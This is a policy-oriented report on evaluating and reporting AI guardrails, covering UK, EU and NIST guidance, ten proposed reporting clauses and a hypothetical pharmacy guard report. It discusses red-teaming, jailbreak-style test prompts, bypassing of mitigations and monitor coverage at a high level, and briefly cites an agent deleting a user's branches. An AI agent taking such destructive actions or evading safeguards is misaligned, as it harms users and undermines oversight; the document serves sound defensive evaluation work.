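Operators who rent a model may not know that it has changed. Running the same 200 prompts every night would immediately reveal a large jump in harmful answers, like the one from 7% to 59% when Pixtral replaced InternVL3. It would probably miss a 2-point loss, so a nightly check that finds no change can't replace the full non-inferiority test when a new version arrives. Operators should also decide in advance whether to keep the old version in service until the new one passes, and what to restrict if the old one is no longer available.

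## What do existing frameworks and laws already ask for?

Government bodies in the UK, the EU and the US have published material on how developers should test AI systems and their safeguards. The UK and EU documents are most specific about resisting misuse and repeating tests after launch. They have much less detail on false blocks, or on which component of a system produced a good result.

### The UK's five steps

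The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The table applies each step to a hypothetical chat assistant.

| Step | What the developer does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| State requirements | Names the misuse to prevent, the people who might attempt it and any assumptions | The safeguards must stop novices from using the assistant to carry out cyberattacks |
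| Plan safeguards | Lists the safeguards that the deployed system will have | Refusal training, an output guard, identity checks and weekly updates to the guard |
| Document evidence | Collects test results, with help or review from third parties | An outside firm spends four weeks trying to get 50 harmful requests answered |
| Plan reassessment | Arranges regular new tests | The firm repeats the exercise every three months with newly discovered attacks |
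| Judge sufficiency | Writes a justification and ideally shares it for criticism | The developer argues that novices would give up first, and an outside expert reviews the argument |

A usage policy can be a starting point for the requirements, but its rules for users need rewording as testable requirements for the safeguards. For example, "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" would become "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model."

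The plan should include three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards, such as a guard model, apply to people who already have access. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a short template of questions for developers to answer during an assessment.

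The institute suggests gathering evidence from red-team attacks, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets. The red team can attack all the safeguards together or individual ones. A developer who tested only the combination would be following the published steps, but couldn't tell what each safeguard contributed.

The example safety case from Clymer and colleagues follows the five steps. It measures account bans on their own, but its main test combines the input and output classifiers with the model's refusal training.

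The institute's summary of the process doesn't mention false blocks. This is understandable in guidance on misuse, but a guard that blocked every request would meet a requirement to prevent misuse. The process also starts from a person with bad intentions, which doesn't fit mistakes like the branch-deletion incident described earlier. An operator could adapt the steps by specifying a type of mistake instead of a type of attacker, but would then need evidence from ordinary work as well as from red-teaming.

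### Who has duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Providers can also show it by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to start a year later. Enforcement can include demanding information or recalling a model.

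A company that refuses to sign the code therefore still has to obey the Act. But signing doesn't guarantee that regulators will be satisfied, because the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety and security chapter may also shape what people expect of developers elsewhere.

That chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must always consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but an agent deleting someone's branches is unlikely to count as one.

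The chapter covers model providers but not other companies that build systems with their models. A bank that rents a model and puts its own guard in front of it has no commitments under the chapter, although other laws may apply. The model's provider should still consider what software it can reasonably foresee people connecting to the model, because that software can change how well the safeguards work.

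### Testing mitigations under the EU code

Companies that sign the European Commission's code commit to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code gives eight examples of mitigations, including monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs, refusal training, and limiting access to vetted users.

The more a company's decision to release a model relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test it. A guardrail needs little testing if the company can show that the model is too weak to help with an attack, but a lot if the guardrail is all that keeps a capable model from helping. The tests have to cover whether mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

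The evaluations must also be scientifically rigorous. The code's examples of rigour include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, describing how the test environment differs from real use, and repeating an evaluation with mitigations of different strengths. The last example comes close to the on/off comparison, since a strength of zero means off. But a company can choose other ways to show rigour, and the code sets no minimum sample size and no maximum miss rate or false block rate.

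The reporting requirements include a more direct comparison. The company must compare the risk with all its mitigations in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and the company must do this at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

This comparison shows how much depends on the mitigations as a group, but not what a particular guard adds. In the hypothetical test described near the start, the model alone gave 12 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, and adding a guard cut that to 5. Suppose the same model would have given 95 with its refusal training removed. A comparison of the kind in the code would then run from 95 to 5, although installing the guard on the normal model prevented only 7 of those 90 harmful answers. (The code compares risks, which also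 depend on who might misuse the model, so a real comparison would involve more than counting answers.)

Evaluators could often measure the guard's contribution themselves, because the code requires companies to give them adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations and, where appropriate, to its activations. The code describes at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

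Outside evaluators also get free access after launch to both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest mitigations. The company can't take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules for publishing their findings, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These provisions could help more with attribution than the reporting requirements do, because evaluators can compare the two versions.

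Companies also have to define measurable criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin that allows for the chance that mitigations fail. This safety margin is broader than the acceptance margin described earlier, which limits the loss on one measured property. Companies must finalise their criteria at least two weeks before release, but testing may well be over by then, so they could still choose the criteria after seeing the results.

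### What goes into the EU report

Before release, the company prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the body that receives reports under the code. The report describes every safety mitigation and its limitations. It also gives all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explains how the company scored them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Each relevant evaluation has to come with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can request more. Even five can expose a large scoring error. In one condition of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the provider's own filter left at least 82% of replies empty, and the judge counted them as refusals. Five random samples would almost certainly have included an empty reply. But if an error affects only 10% of replies, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples will show it.

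Customers see much less than the AI Office does. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations, but a business choosing a model can't rely on it to include a guard's error rates.

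The AI Office can also request a detailed account of how the model fits into larger systems and how their software components feed into each other. The company must keep this account for at least ten years after release. This account is the closest the code comes to requiring the coverage figures discussed earlier. It could reveal that a guard never receives images, but because it only describes the design, it doesn't measure what share of an agent's actions a check reviewed.

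The code is more explicit about attribution after an incident. When a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has to analyse the root cause, including any mitigation that failed or that someone bypassed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the company can leave this analysis for the final report, due within 60 days after it resolves the incident.

### When EU rules require new tests

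The Model Report has to state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would stop holding. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report. Other grounds for an update include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for example after further training or the addition of new tools
- a material change in how people use the model or connect it to other systems
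- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate

If the company causes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

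These triggers overlap with most of those suggested earlier for inference-time interventions, but they depend on the company recognising that a change is material. Guan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data removed much of a model's safety training. A company that didn't expect this might see no reason to test again. The code doesn't list a new guard or threshold as a trigger, although it would count as one if the justification depended on the previous guard or threshold.

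### NIST's guidance

NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance for developers. The second public draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers misuse of models that have both beneficial and dangerous uses. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, lists four of the main recommendations: anticipate a model's risks, plan how to manage them, test thoroughly before release and monitor for harm afterwards.

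NIST's first draft listed "nascent methods to evaluate safeguards" among the main challenges, according to Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association.

NIST has since drafted a general guide to testing language models and agents, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with each score and advises against generalising beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure. A further NIST publication addresses evaluators who leave their assumptions unstated or mix up different measures of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

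This advice would improve almost any test of a guard, but even a precise score for a complete system doesn't measure what the guard added.

Guidance on monitoring after launch is less developed. Drawing on a literature review and three workshops held in 2025, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Operators need such methods to measure false blocks and misses on real traffic, so many will have to design their own for now.

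NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models itself. A NIST presentation (2026) describes agreements under which the centre gets access to models before and after deployment and shares results confidentially to improve safeguards. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, and it keeps unfixed weaknesses away from attackers. However, companies buying these models don't see the results.

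### What developers disclose

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which adapt risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also notes that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. A company might then have to answer to a regulator for promises it made voluntarily, so the exact wording of those promises matters.

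Other researchers have compared such promises with the EU code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that correspond to each safety measure in the code's third draft. The Future of Life Institute (2025) similarly compared several companies' frameworks with the final measures. These comparisons are useful for finding out what a company has committed to, but only test results can provide evidence that its safeguards work.

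Companies publish test results, but the contents vary, even within one company. Anthropic gave a false block rate in its engineering account of auto mode but not in its later comparison with human testers.

### Where the gaps are

The table compares the two sets of instructions that deal most directly with testing safeguards. "Partly" means a requirement covers some of the check or could produce the necessary evidence.

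| Check | AI Security Institute's summary of its five steps | European Commission's code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |
| On/off comparison | Not mentioned | Partly: all mitigations together, compared with the fully elicited model |
| Attribution to a component | Optional: the red team may test safeguards individually | Partly: root cause analysis after a serious incident |
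| Coverage | Not mentioned | Partly: a description of how components connect, on request |
| Control properties under shifted prompts | Not mentioned | Partly: adversarial tests of mitigations, with no required test of acceptable requests |
| Tests of the correction step | Not mentioned | Not explicit, though mitigations must "work as planned" |
| Retesting | Yes, regularly | Yes, after material changes and usually every six months for the most capable models |

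None of these gaps prevents a developer from doing more. The EU code treats many of its lists as minimum requirements and encourages companies to improve on current methods. A company could use its next Model Report to compare results with each guard on and off. It could probably publish the comparison too, since an attacker couldn't learn how to get past a guard from an overall error rate.

The gaps could still affect what developers do, because testing time is limited and the required tests will usually come first. The EU code's introductory principles recognise the value of precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly restricting useful biomedical work, but the code does not require developers to measure how much acceptable work a safeguard blocks. A company that strengthens its guard to pass adversarial tests could block more acceptable requests without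 having to report the increase.

One reason for regulators to focus on misses is that customers already punish false blocks. People who can't get their work done complain or switch to another product, while the victims of a cyberattack usually have no relationship with the company whose model assisted it. This argument is fairly convincing for common requests but much weaker for small groups of users, such as Swahili speakers on a mostly English service, because losing them would barely affect a company's revenue.

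## How could these checks be written into a reporting standard?

A vendor can call a guard "robust" without committing to a specific result. There is no common standard for evaluating guard models, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI products. Pakzad (2026) points out in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that guardrails also get far less scrutiny than the models they govern. A reporting standard would specify what operators must measure and disclose, so that buyers and regulators could compare products.

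### What makes a requirement testable

A requirement is testable if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether an intervention met it. "The guardrail is robust" isn't testable, because one reader might take it to mean that the guardrail catches new jailbreaks and another that it works in Spanish. A testable version needs five things.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Example |
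|---|---|---|
| Object | What exactly is under test | Guard G, version 2.0, at a threshold of 0.70, in front of model M |
| Measurement | What the tester counts | Acceptable questions in Spanish that the assistant leaves unanswered |
| Comparison | What the count is compared with | The same questions with the guard off |
| Margin | How large a loss is too large | 3 percentage points, at the upper end of the 95% interval |
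| Verifier | Who can check the result | An outside firm that holds the questions and answers |

Together these give a claim that testing could disprove: "Turning on guard G 2.0 at a threshold of 0.70 adds at most 3 percentage points to the share of acceptable Spanish questions left unanswered, at the upper end of the 95% interval, and an outside firm can check the records." This claim is much narrower than "robust" seemed to be. It covers one language and one kind of error, so a standard needs several such clauses.

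In the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for how AI developers should report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. They avoided vague questions like "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which a developer could satisfy with an uninformative sentence. They preferred narrower ones, such as whether the report describes the question writers' experience in the field.

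### Ten draft clauses

The clauses below are this reference's own proposal. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested them as a set. "Operator" means the organisation that puts the system into use.

1. Exact configuration. The operator must identify the model, the intervention, their versions, settings and instructions, and the version of each test, precisely enough for someone else to repeat the work.
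2. Intended effect. Before testing, the operator must name the behaviour that the intervention should change and the smallest improvement that would justify using it.
3. Attribution and coverage. The operator must report results with the intervention on and off, count its blocks separately from the model's own refusals, and give the share of outputs or actions it reviews in each channel.
4. Control properties. Before testing, the operator must list the related behaviours that the intervention has to leave unchanged, with an acceptance margin for each. At least one must concern acceptable requests or useful work.
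5. Familiar and shifted prompts. (The full text follows this list.)
6. Error rates. The operator must report the miss rate and false block rate at the threshold in use, with 95% intervals and a limit declared in advance for each. The false block rate must come from traffic in its natural proportions. A missing verdict counts as a miss if the system then lets harm through, and as a false block if it stops something acceptable.
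7. Correction outcomes. The operator must report how many flagged cases end in a harmful result, a useful one, a block or a handover to a person. Someone with no part in the correction must judge the results.
8. Failure behaviour. The operator must state what the system does when the monitor, the correction step or the human reviewer is unavailable, and demonstrate it by disabling each in turn.
9. Exclusions. The operator must list the channels, languages, users and harms that the tests left out, and either keep the system away from them or name the person who accepted the risk.
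10. Expiry. The operator must give a date on which the report lapses and the changes that would end it sooner.

The fifth clause needs the most detail, because an operator who chooses the prompts can easily choose ones that the intervention handles well.

> **Clause 5. Familiar and shifted prompts.** (a) The operator must test the intended effect and every control property on familiar prompts and on at least three kinds of shifted prompt. These must include every language the service supports, and adversarial prompts if anyone could gain by bypassing the intervention. (b) The operator must run the same prompts with the intervention on and off, and keep the configuration in clause 1 fixed throughout. (c) Someone other than the developer must hold back at least one kind of shifted prompt until the design is final. (d) For each kind of prompt, the operator must report the number of independent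 prompts, the result with the intervention off, the result with it on, and the change with its 95% interval. An average across kinds does not satisfy this clause. (e) The intervention fails if the unfavourable end of any interval falls outside the margin the operator declared before the test, or if a required result is missing.

Part (e) treats a missing result as a failure because an operator could otherwise pass by leaving out the hardest language. Language matters even for a guard that follows written rules. When Pakzad's team gave guardrails identical policies in English and Farsi, the guardrails' scores differed between the two languages.

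The first clause matters because a small difference in configuration can change a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's developers later ran both models on their harder version, which requires finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Someone who read only the first result would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

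A guardrail's behavior also depends on the model inside it. In a demonstration with 35 conference participants, Pakzad let guardrails search the web before judging an answer. The guardrail searched on every run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but averaged only 0.2 tool calls per run with GPT-5 Nano. If a report named the guardrail but not the model inside it, readers couldn't tell whether the guardrail normally checked any facts.

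### A specimen report

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add an output guard to a web assistant that answers questions about medicines. The guard reads each draft answer together with the customer's question. If it flags the draft, a pharmacist on duty takes over the conversation. Before testing, the chain sends its limits to an outside testing firm, which keeps a dated copy.

| Clause | Entry in the report | Result |
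|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration | Model M 4.1, guard G 2.0, threshold 0.70, with full instructions and test versions in an annex | Complete |
| 2. Intended effect | Prevent dangerous advice about medicines, in at least 5 of every 100 harmful requests | See clause 5 |
| 3. Attribution and coverage | Of 1,000 familiar harmful requests, the model alone handles 920 safely and the guard stops 68 of the other 80. The guard reads all of 5,000 sampled web answers and none of 500 telephone answers | Pass for web chat |
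| 4. Control property | Answering acceptable questions, with at most 3 percentage points more left unanswered | See clause 5 |
| 6. Error rates | Misses 15% of harmful answers (interval 9% to 24%, limit 25%). Blocks 0.3% of 10,000 acceptable answers in a pilot (0.2% to 0.4%, limit 1%) | Pass |
| 7. Correction | The pharmacist gives a safe and useful reply within ten minutes in 184 of 200 flagged cases, or 92% (87% to 95%, limit at least 85%). The other 16 customers get a late reply, and none gets a harmful one | Pass |
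| 8. Failure behaviour | If the guard is down, a pharmacist takes over. If no pharmacist is free, the customer gets a fixed message with emergency contacts. The system does this in all 12 staged outages | Pass |
| 9. Exclusions | The telephone line, photographs of labels, and languages other than English and Spanish | Switched off for the assistant |
| 10. Expiry | Six months, or any change to the items in clause 1 | Dated |

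For clause 5, the outside firm wrote 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable questions for each row of the next table, and withheld the jailbreak-style wording until the design was final. The guard screened the drafts customers would have received without it, so it could only remove answers. Intervals are in brackets.

| Questions | Harmful answers, off → on | Harmful answers prevented (at least 5 points) | Acceptable questions unanswered, off → on | Extra unanswered (at most 3 points) | Result |
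|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar English | 8.0% → 1.2% | 6.8 (5.4 to 8.5) | 2.0% → 3.0% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.8) | Pass |
| Spanish | 8.6% → 1.4% | 7.2 (5.8 to 9.0) | 2.4% → 7.0% | 4.6 (3.5 to 6.1) | Fail |
| Late in a long conversation | 9.1% → 1.3% | 7.8 (6.3 to 9.6) | 2.2% → 3.5% | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.2) | Pass |
| Jailbreak-style wording | 14.0% → 1.8% | 12.2 (10.3 to 14.4) | 3.1% → 4.6% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) | Pass |

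The guard works as a safeguard in Spanish, but it stops too many acceptable answers. Averaging the four rows would have hidden this, because the overall increase is 2.1 points with an upper end of 2.6, which is within the margin. The pilot's false block rate of 0.3% doesn't show the problem either, because few pilot customers wrote in Spanish.

The pharmacy had declared that it would launch the assistant only on traffic for which every check passed, so it launches for English web chat and keeps sending Spanish speakers straight to a pharmacist. If it receives 20,000 acceptable Spanish questions a month, launching in Spanish would leave about 920 more of them unanswered, which exceeds the 600 allowed by the pharmacy's own margin.

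Raising the guard's threshold for Spanish might fix the problem, but it could also make the guard miss more harmful answers. In a test of the same size, the guard could miss at most eight more and still pass the check on harm prevented. The pharmacy would also need new Spanish questions for the retest, and the configuration in clause 1 would have to include the software that detects a customer's language.

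### Do reporting standards change what people report?

Medicine has the longest experience with reporting standards. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The latest edition, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's principle that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

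Journals that endorse CONSORT publish somewhat more complete trial reports. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. For example, they were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments. But none of the evaluations had randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so the reports may have been more complete because journals with better editors were more likely to endorse it.

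Reporting has also improved slowly. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used a language model to rate 21,041 trials. The share of CONSORT items reported rose from 34% in the 1990s to 57% in 2010–2024. Across the whole period, only 16% of papers described the allocation mechanism, one of the main protections against bias.

Researchers have since run randomised experiments on ways to improve compliance. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues gave some authors a checklist customised to their trial (*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, 2016). Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed peer reviewers the ten most important items, first for papers with trial results and separately for papers describing planned trials (*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, 2023). Blanco, Schroter and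 colleagues had a CONSORT specialist check eight items and send authors precise requests for whatever was missing (*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, 2020).

| What the journal added | Papers | Items adequately reported, with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customised checklist for authors | 197 | 51% | 47% |
| A reminder to reviewers, for trial results | 243 | 69% | 67% |
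| A reminder to reviewers, for trial plans | 178 | 46% | 46% |
| A specialist who checks and asks for changes | 24 | 88% | 71% |

Only the specialist made a clear difference. That experiment was small, with one checker at one journal, and the researchers estimated final scores for six papers it rejected. Each check took about 87 minutes. The pattern is still plausible, because authors and reviewers in the other experiments could ignore what they received, while the specialist's requests arrived with the editor's decision letter.

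A completed checklist without such a check may be worse than none if it reassures editors. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues compared 12 published trials with the checklists their authors had submitted (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, 2018). Six had used the wrong checklist, and five of the other six had claimed to report something that was missing, incomplete or in a different place. Twelve papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a ticked item may not be reported as claimed.

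Language models could reduce the work of checking whether reports follow the standard. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models performed modestly overall but were good at recognising well-reported items. They would be useful for a first pass, but a person would still have to look for missing items, which is a checker's main job.

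### The record in AI

Developers of AI models have their own reporting format, the model card, a short document published with a model. They tend to complete the technical parts and neglect the parts about safety and limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, about 60% covered uses the model is unsuitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 378 cards and similarly found that developers rarely wrote about ethical considerations or caveats.

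Public attention doesn't seem to make documentation more complete. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the most popular models on Hugging Face were documented no more fully than less popular ones. Under a standard for interventions, operators would probably also fill in clause 1 but leave the exclusions in clause 9 nearly blank.

Test scores are often published without the details needed to repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developers filled in none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported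 a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups.

Reports on dangerous capabilities are more detailed but still uneven. Reed and colleagues compared STREAM's criteria with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, partly or fully, by at least one report, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other. But no test in the Claude report met more than 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 that applied.

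None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. One of these is that developers specify what results would have changed their conclusion. Declared margins serve the same purpose in the draft clauses. If leading developers leave this out, an operator with fewer staff is unlikely to volunteer it.

These reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether STREAM improves anything. Few AI standards have evidence of their effects. According to a NIST report described in GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, drafters often have no formal way to measure a standard's adoption or effects. One simple measure for the draft clauses would be the share of reports that include a failed check. If hundreds of operators report and none reports a failed check, they are probably setting generous margins or publishing only their successes.

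### Fixed pass marks or declared margins?

The draft clauses let operators choose their own margins. A standard could instead set pass marks, such as a maximum miss rate of 10%. This would make products easy to compare and stop an operator from declaring a margin so loose that any product would pass.

It is hard to set the same limits on misses and false blocks for every product, because the right balance between them depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform may tolerate a few misses to avoid blocking harmless content, while a clinical tool may accept more false blocks to avoid a single dangerous answer. Shared limits would be too strict for the platform or too lax for the clinical tool. A fixed miss rate would also need a fixed test set, which developers would soon learn to pass.

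Reed and colleagues favour a softer version for capability tests, in which developers would publish in advance what evidence would indicate a higher level of risk, but could revise their interpretation as they learned more. This seems reasonable while the science is young. For interventions, though, a margin doesn't constrain an operator who can revise it after a failure, so operators should report any revision beside the original figure and explain the change.

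Letting operators choose their own margins makes most sense for false blocks, which customers already punish. Operators have less reason to set a strict limit on misses that harm outsiders, so there is a stronger case for a regulator to set the maximum. Operators could still declare their own margins for everything else.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Some of the information that the draft clauses require would help an attacker, such as the list of untested channels and languages in Clause 9. Publishing the held-out prompts would also ruin them for later tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends stating the tested configuration, uncertainty and limitations, but withholding details that could enable misuse or undermine an evaluation.

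Developers could use confidentiality as an excuse to leave out whatever looks bad. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a developer omit a sensitive detail only if an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, has seen it and confirms this in the report. They also let a developer redact major parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

For the pharmacy, the public version would contain both tables, including the failure in Spanish, because overall rates would give an attacker almost no help. The annex would hold the guard's exact instructions, the test questions and the individual answers that the guard missed. It is harder to decide which of the two should list exclusions. The public version should say that the telephone line has no guard, because customers need to know and anyone who calls could find out anyway. If an excluded channel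 were still in service and attackers didn't know about it, closing it would be better than hiding the entry.

Customers who can't read the annex have to trust the organisation that did, so the public version should name that organisation and list the clauses it checked.

### One standard or several

The specimen report needed 8,000 test questions, which a large pharmacy chain might manage but a small charity would not. Reuel and colleagues argue more generally against long compulsory checklists, which duplicate work and which developers have been slow to adopt. Their format accepts partial reports, because a few completed fields in a common structure are more useful than none.

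That argument is strong for a public archive of benchmark scores, where a missing field inconveniences the reader, but weaker for a deployment decision, which may depend on the missing field, such as the false block rate.

A standard could instead have tiers, with lighter requirements for some operators. CONSORT's history suggests that there should be few tiers and that it should be obvious which one applies. CONSORT has separate extensions for different trial designs, and in Hopewell and colleagues' experiment, authors chose the wrong extension or missed the right one for more than a fifth of the papers. More than a third of the manuscripts that authors registered were excluded from the analysis, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials.

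The standard could ask every operator for the same ten entries, but require larger samples and more independent checkers where a miss could cause more harm. This would make more sense than assigning tiers by company size, which would be easy but a poor guide to danger. A three-person firm whose agent can delete customers' databases can do more damage than a multinational's recipe assistant. A small operator with a low-risk product could declare a wide margin, run a few hundred prompts, and report an interval that shows readers how little the test could rule out.

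A vendor could further reduce the work of reporting by supplying its guard's configuration and error rates on standard prompts once for all customers. Each operator would still have to measure attribution, coverage and correction outcomes, because these depend on the model and software around the guard.

Operators also face several regulators, so they may have to report the same information more than once. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a way to limit this duplication: a single reporting standard designed to satisfy three regulatory frameworks on how companies use AI models internally. Operators could write a similar core report for interventions, with short additions where a particular law requires more.

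### Who checks the report

The CONSORT experiments are a good reason to require an independent check, but reading a report takes much less work than repeating its tests. In the 87 minutes that the specialist spent on a medical paper, an assessor could see whether the pharmacy had filled in every clause, but not whether the counts were right.

Spot checks are a useful compromise. Suppose an assessor picks 50 of the pharmacy's test records at random and rejudges each answer. If 10% of the recorded judgements are wrong, the assessor has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 40%, so a sample with no errors makes a high error rate unlikely but can easily miss a low one. The assessor should also be able to rerun some prompts on the live system to confirm that its configuration matches the report.

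An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays. Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, and the comparison included several of NVIDIA's own. It describes its analysis as independent. It also published the instructions, datasets and main settings for each guard, which is worth more than that assurance because a sceptic could repeat the tests. If an operator hires an assessor privately and nobody else can see the full results, the assessor's independence would need stronger protection, such as a contract that doesn't depend on the outcome.

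### When a checklist replaces judgement

McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a flawed evaluation, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The draft clauses go further by requiring checks that can fail, but an operator could still pass them all by using easy prompts or a control property that was never at risk.

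Applying the criteria also takes judgement. Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most of the tests separately, discussed every disagreement as a group and invited the companies to object. They still expect reasonable people to dispute some of their scores. An assessor who only counted completed boxes would work faster, but would give full marks to the empty sentences the criteria are meant to exclude.

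Two of STREAM's criteria cover how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. An operator's report could include both, along with the name of the person who made the decision and their reasons. That person should be free to refuse a system that has passed. In the pharmacy's English test, for example, 12 harmful answers got past the guard, well within the limit. If a pharmacist read them and found that all 12 gave a dangerous dose of the same common painkiller, the sensible decision would be to delay the launch.
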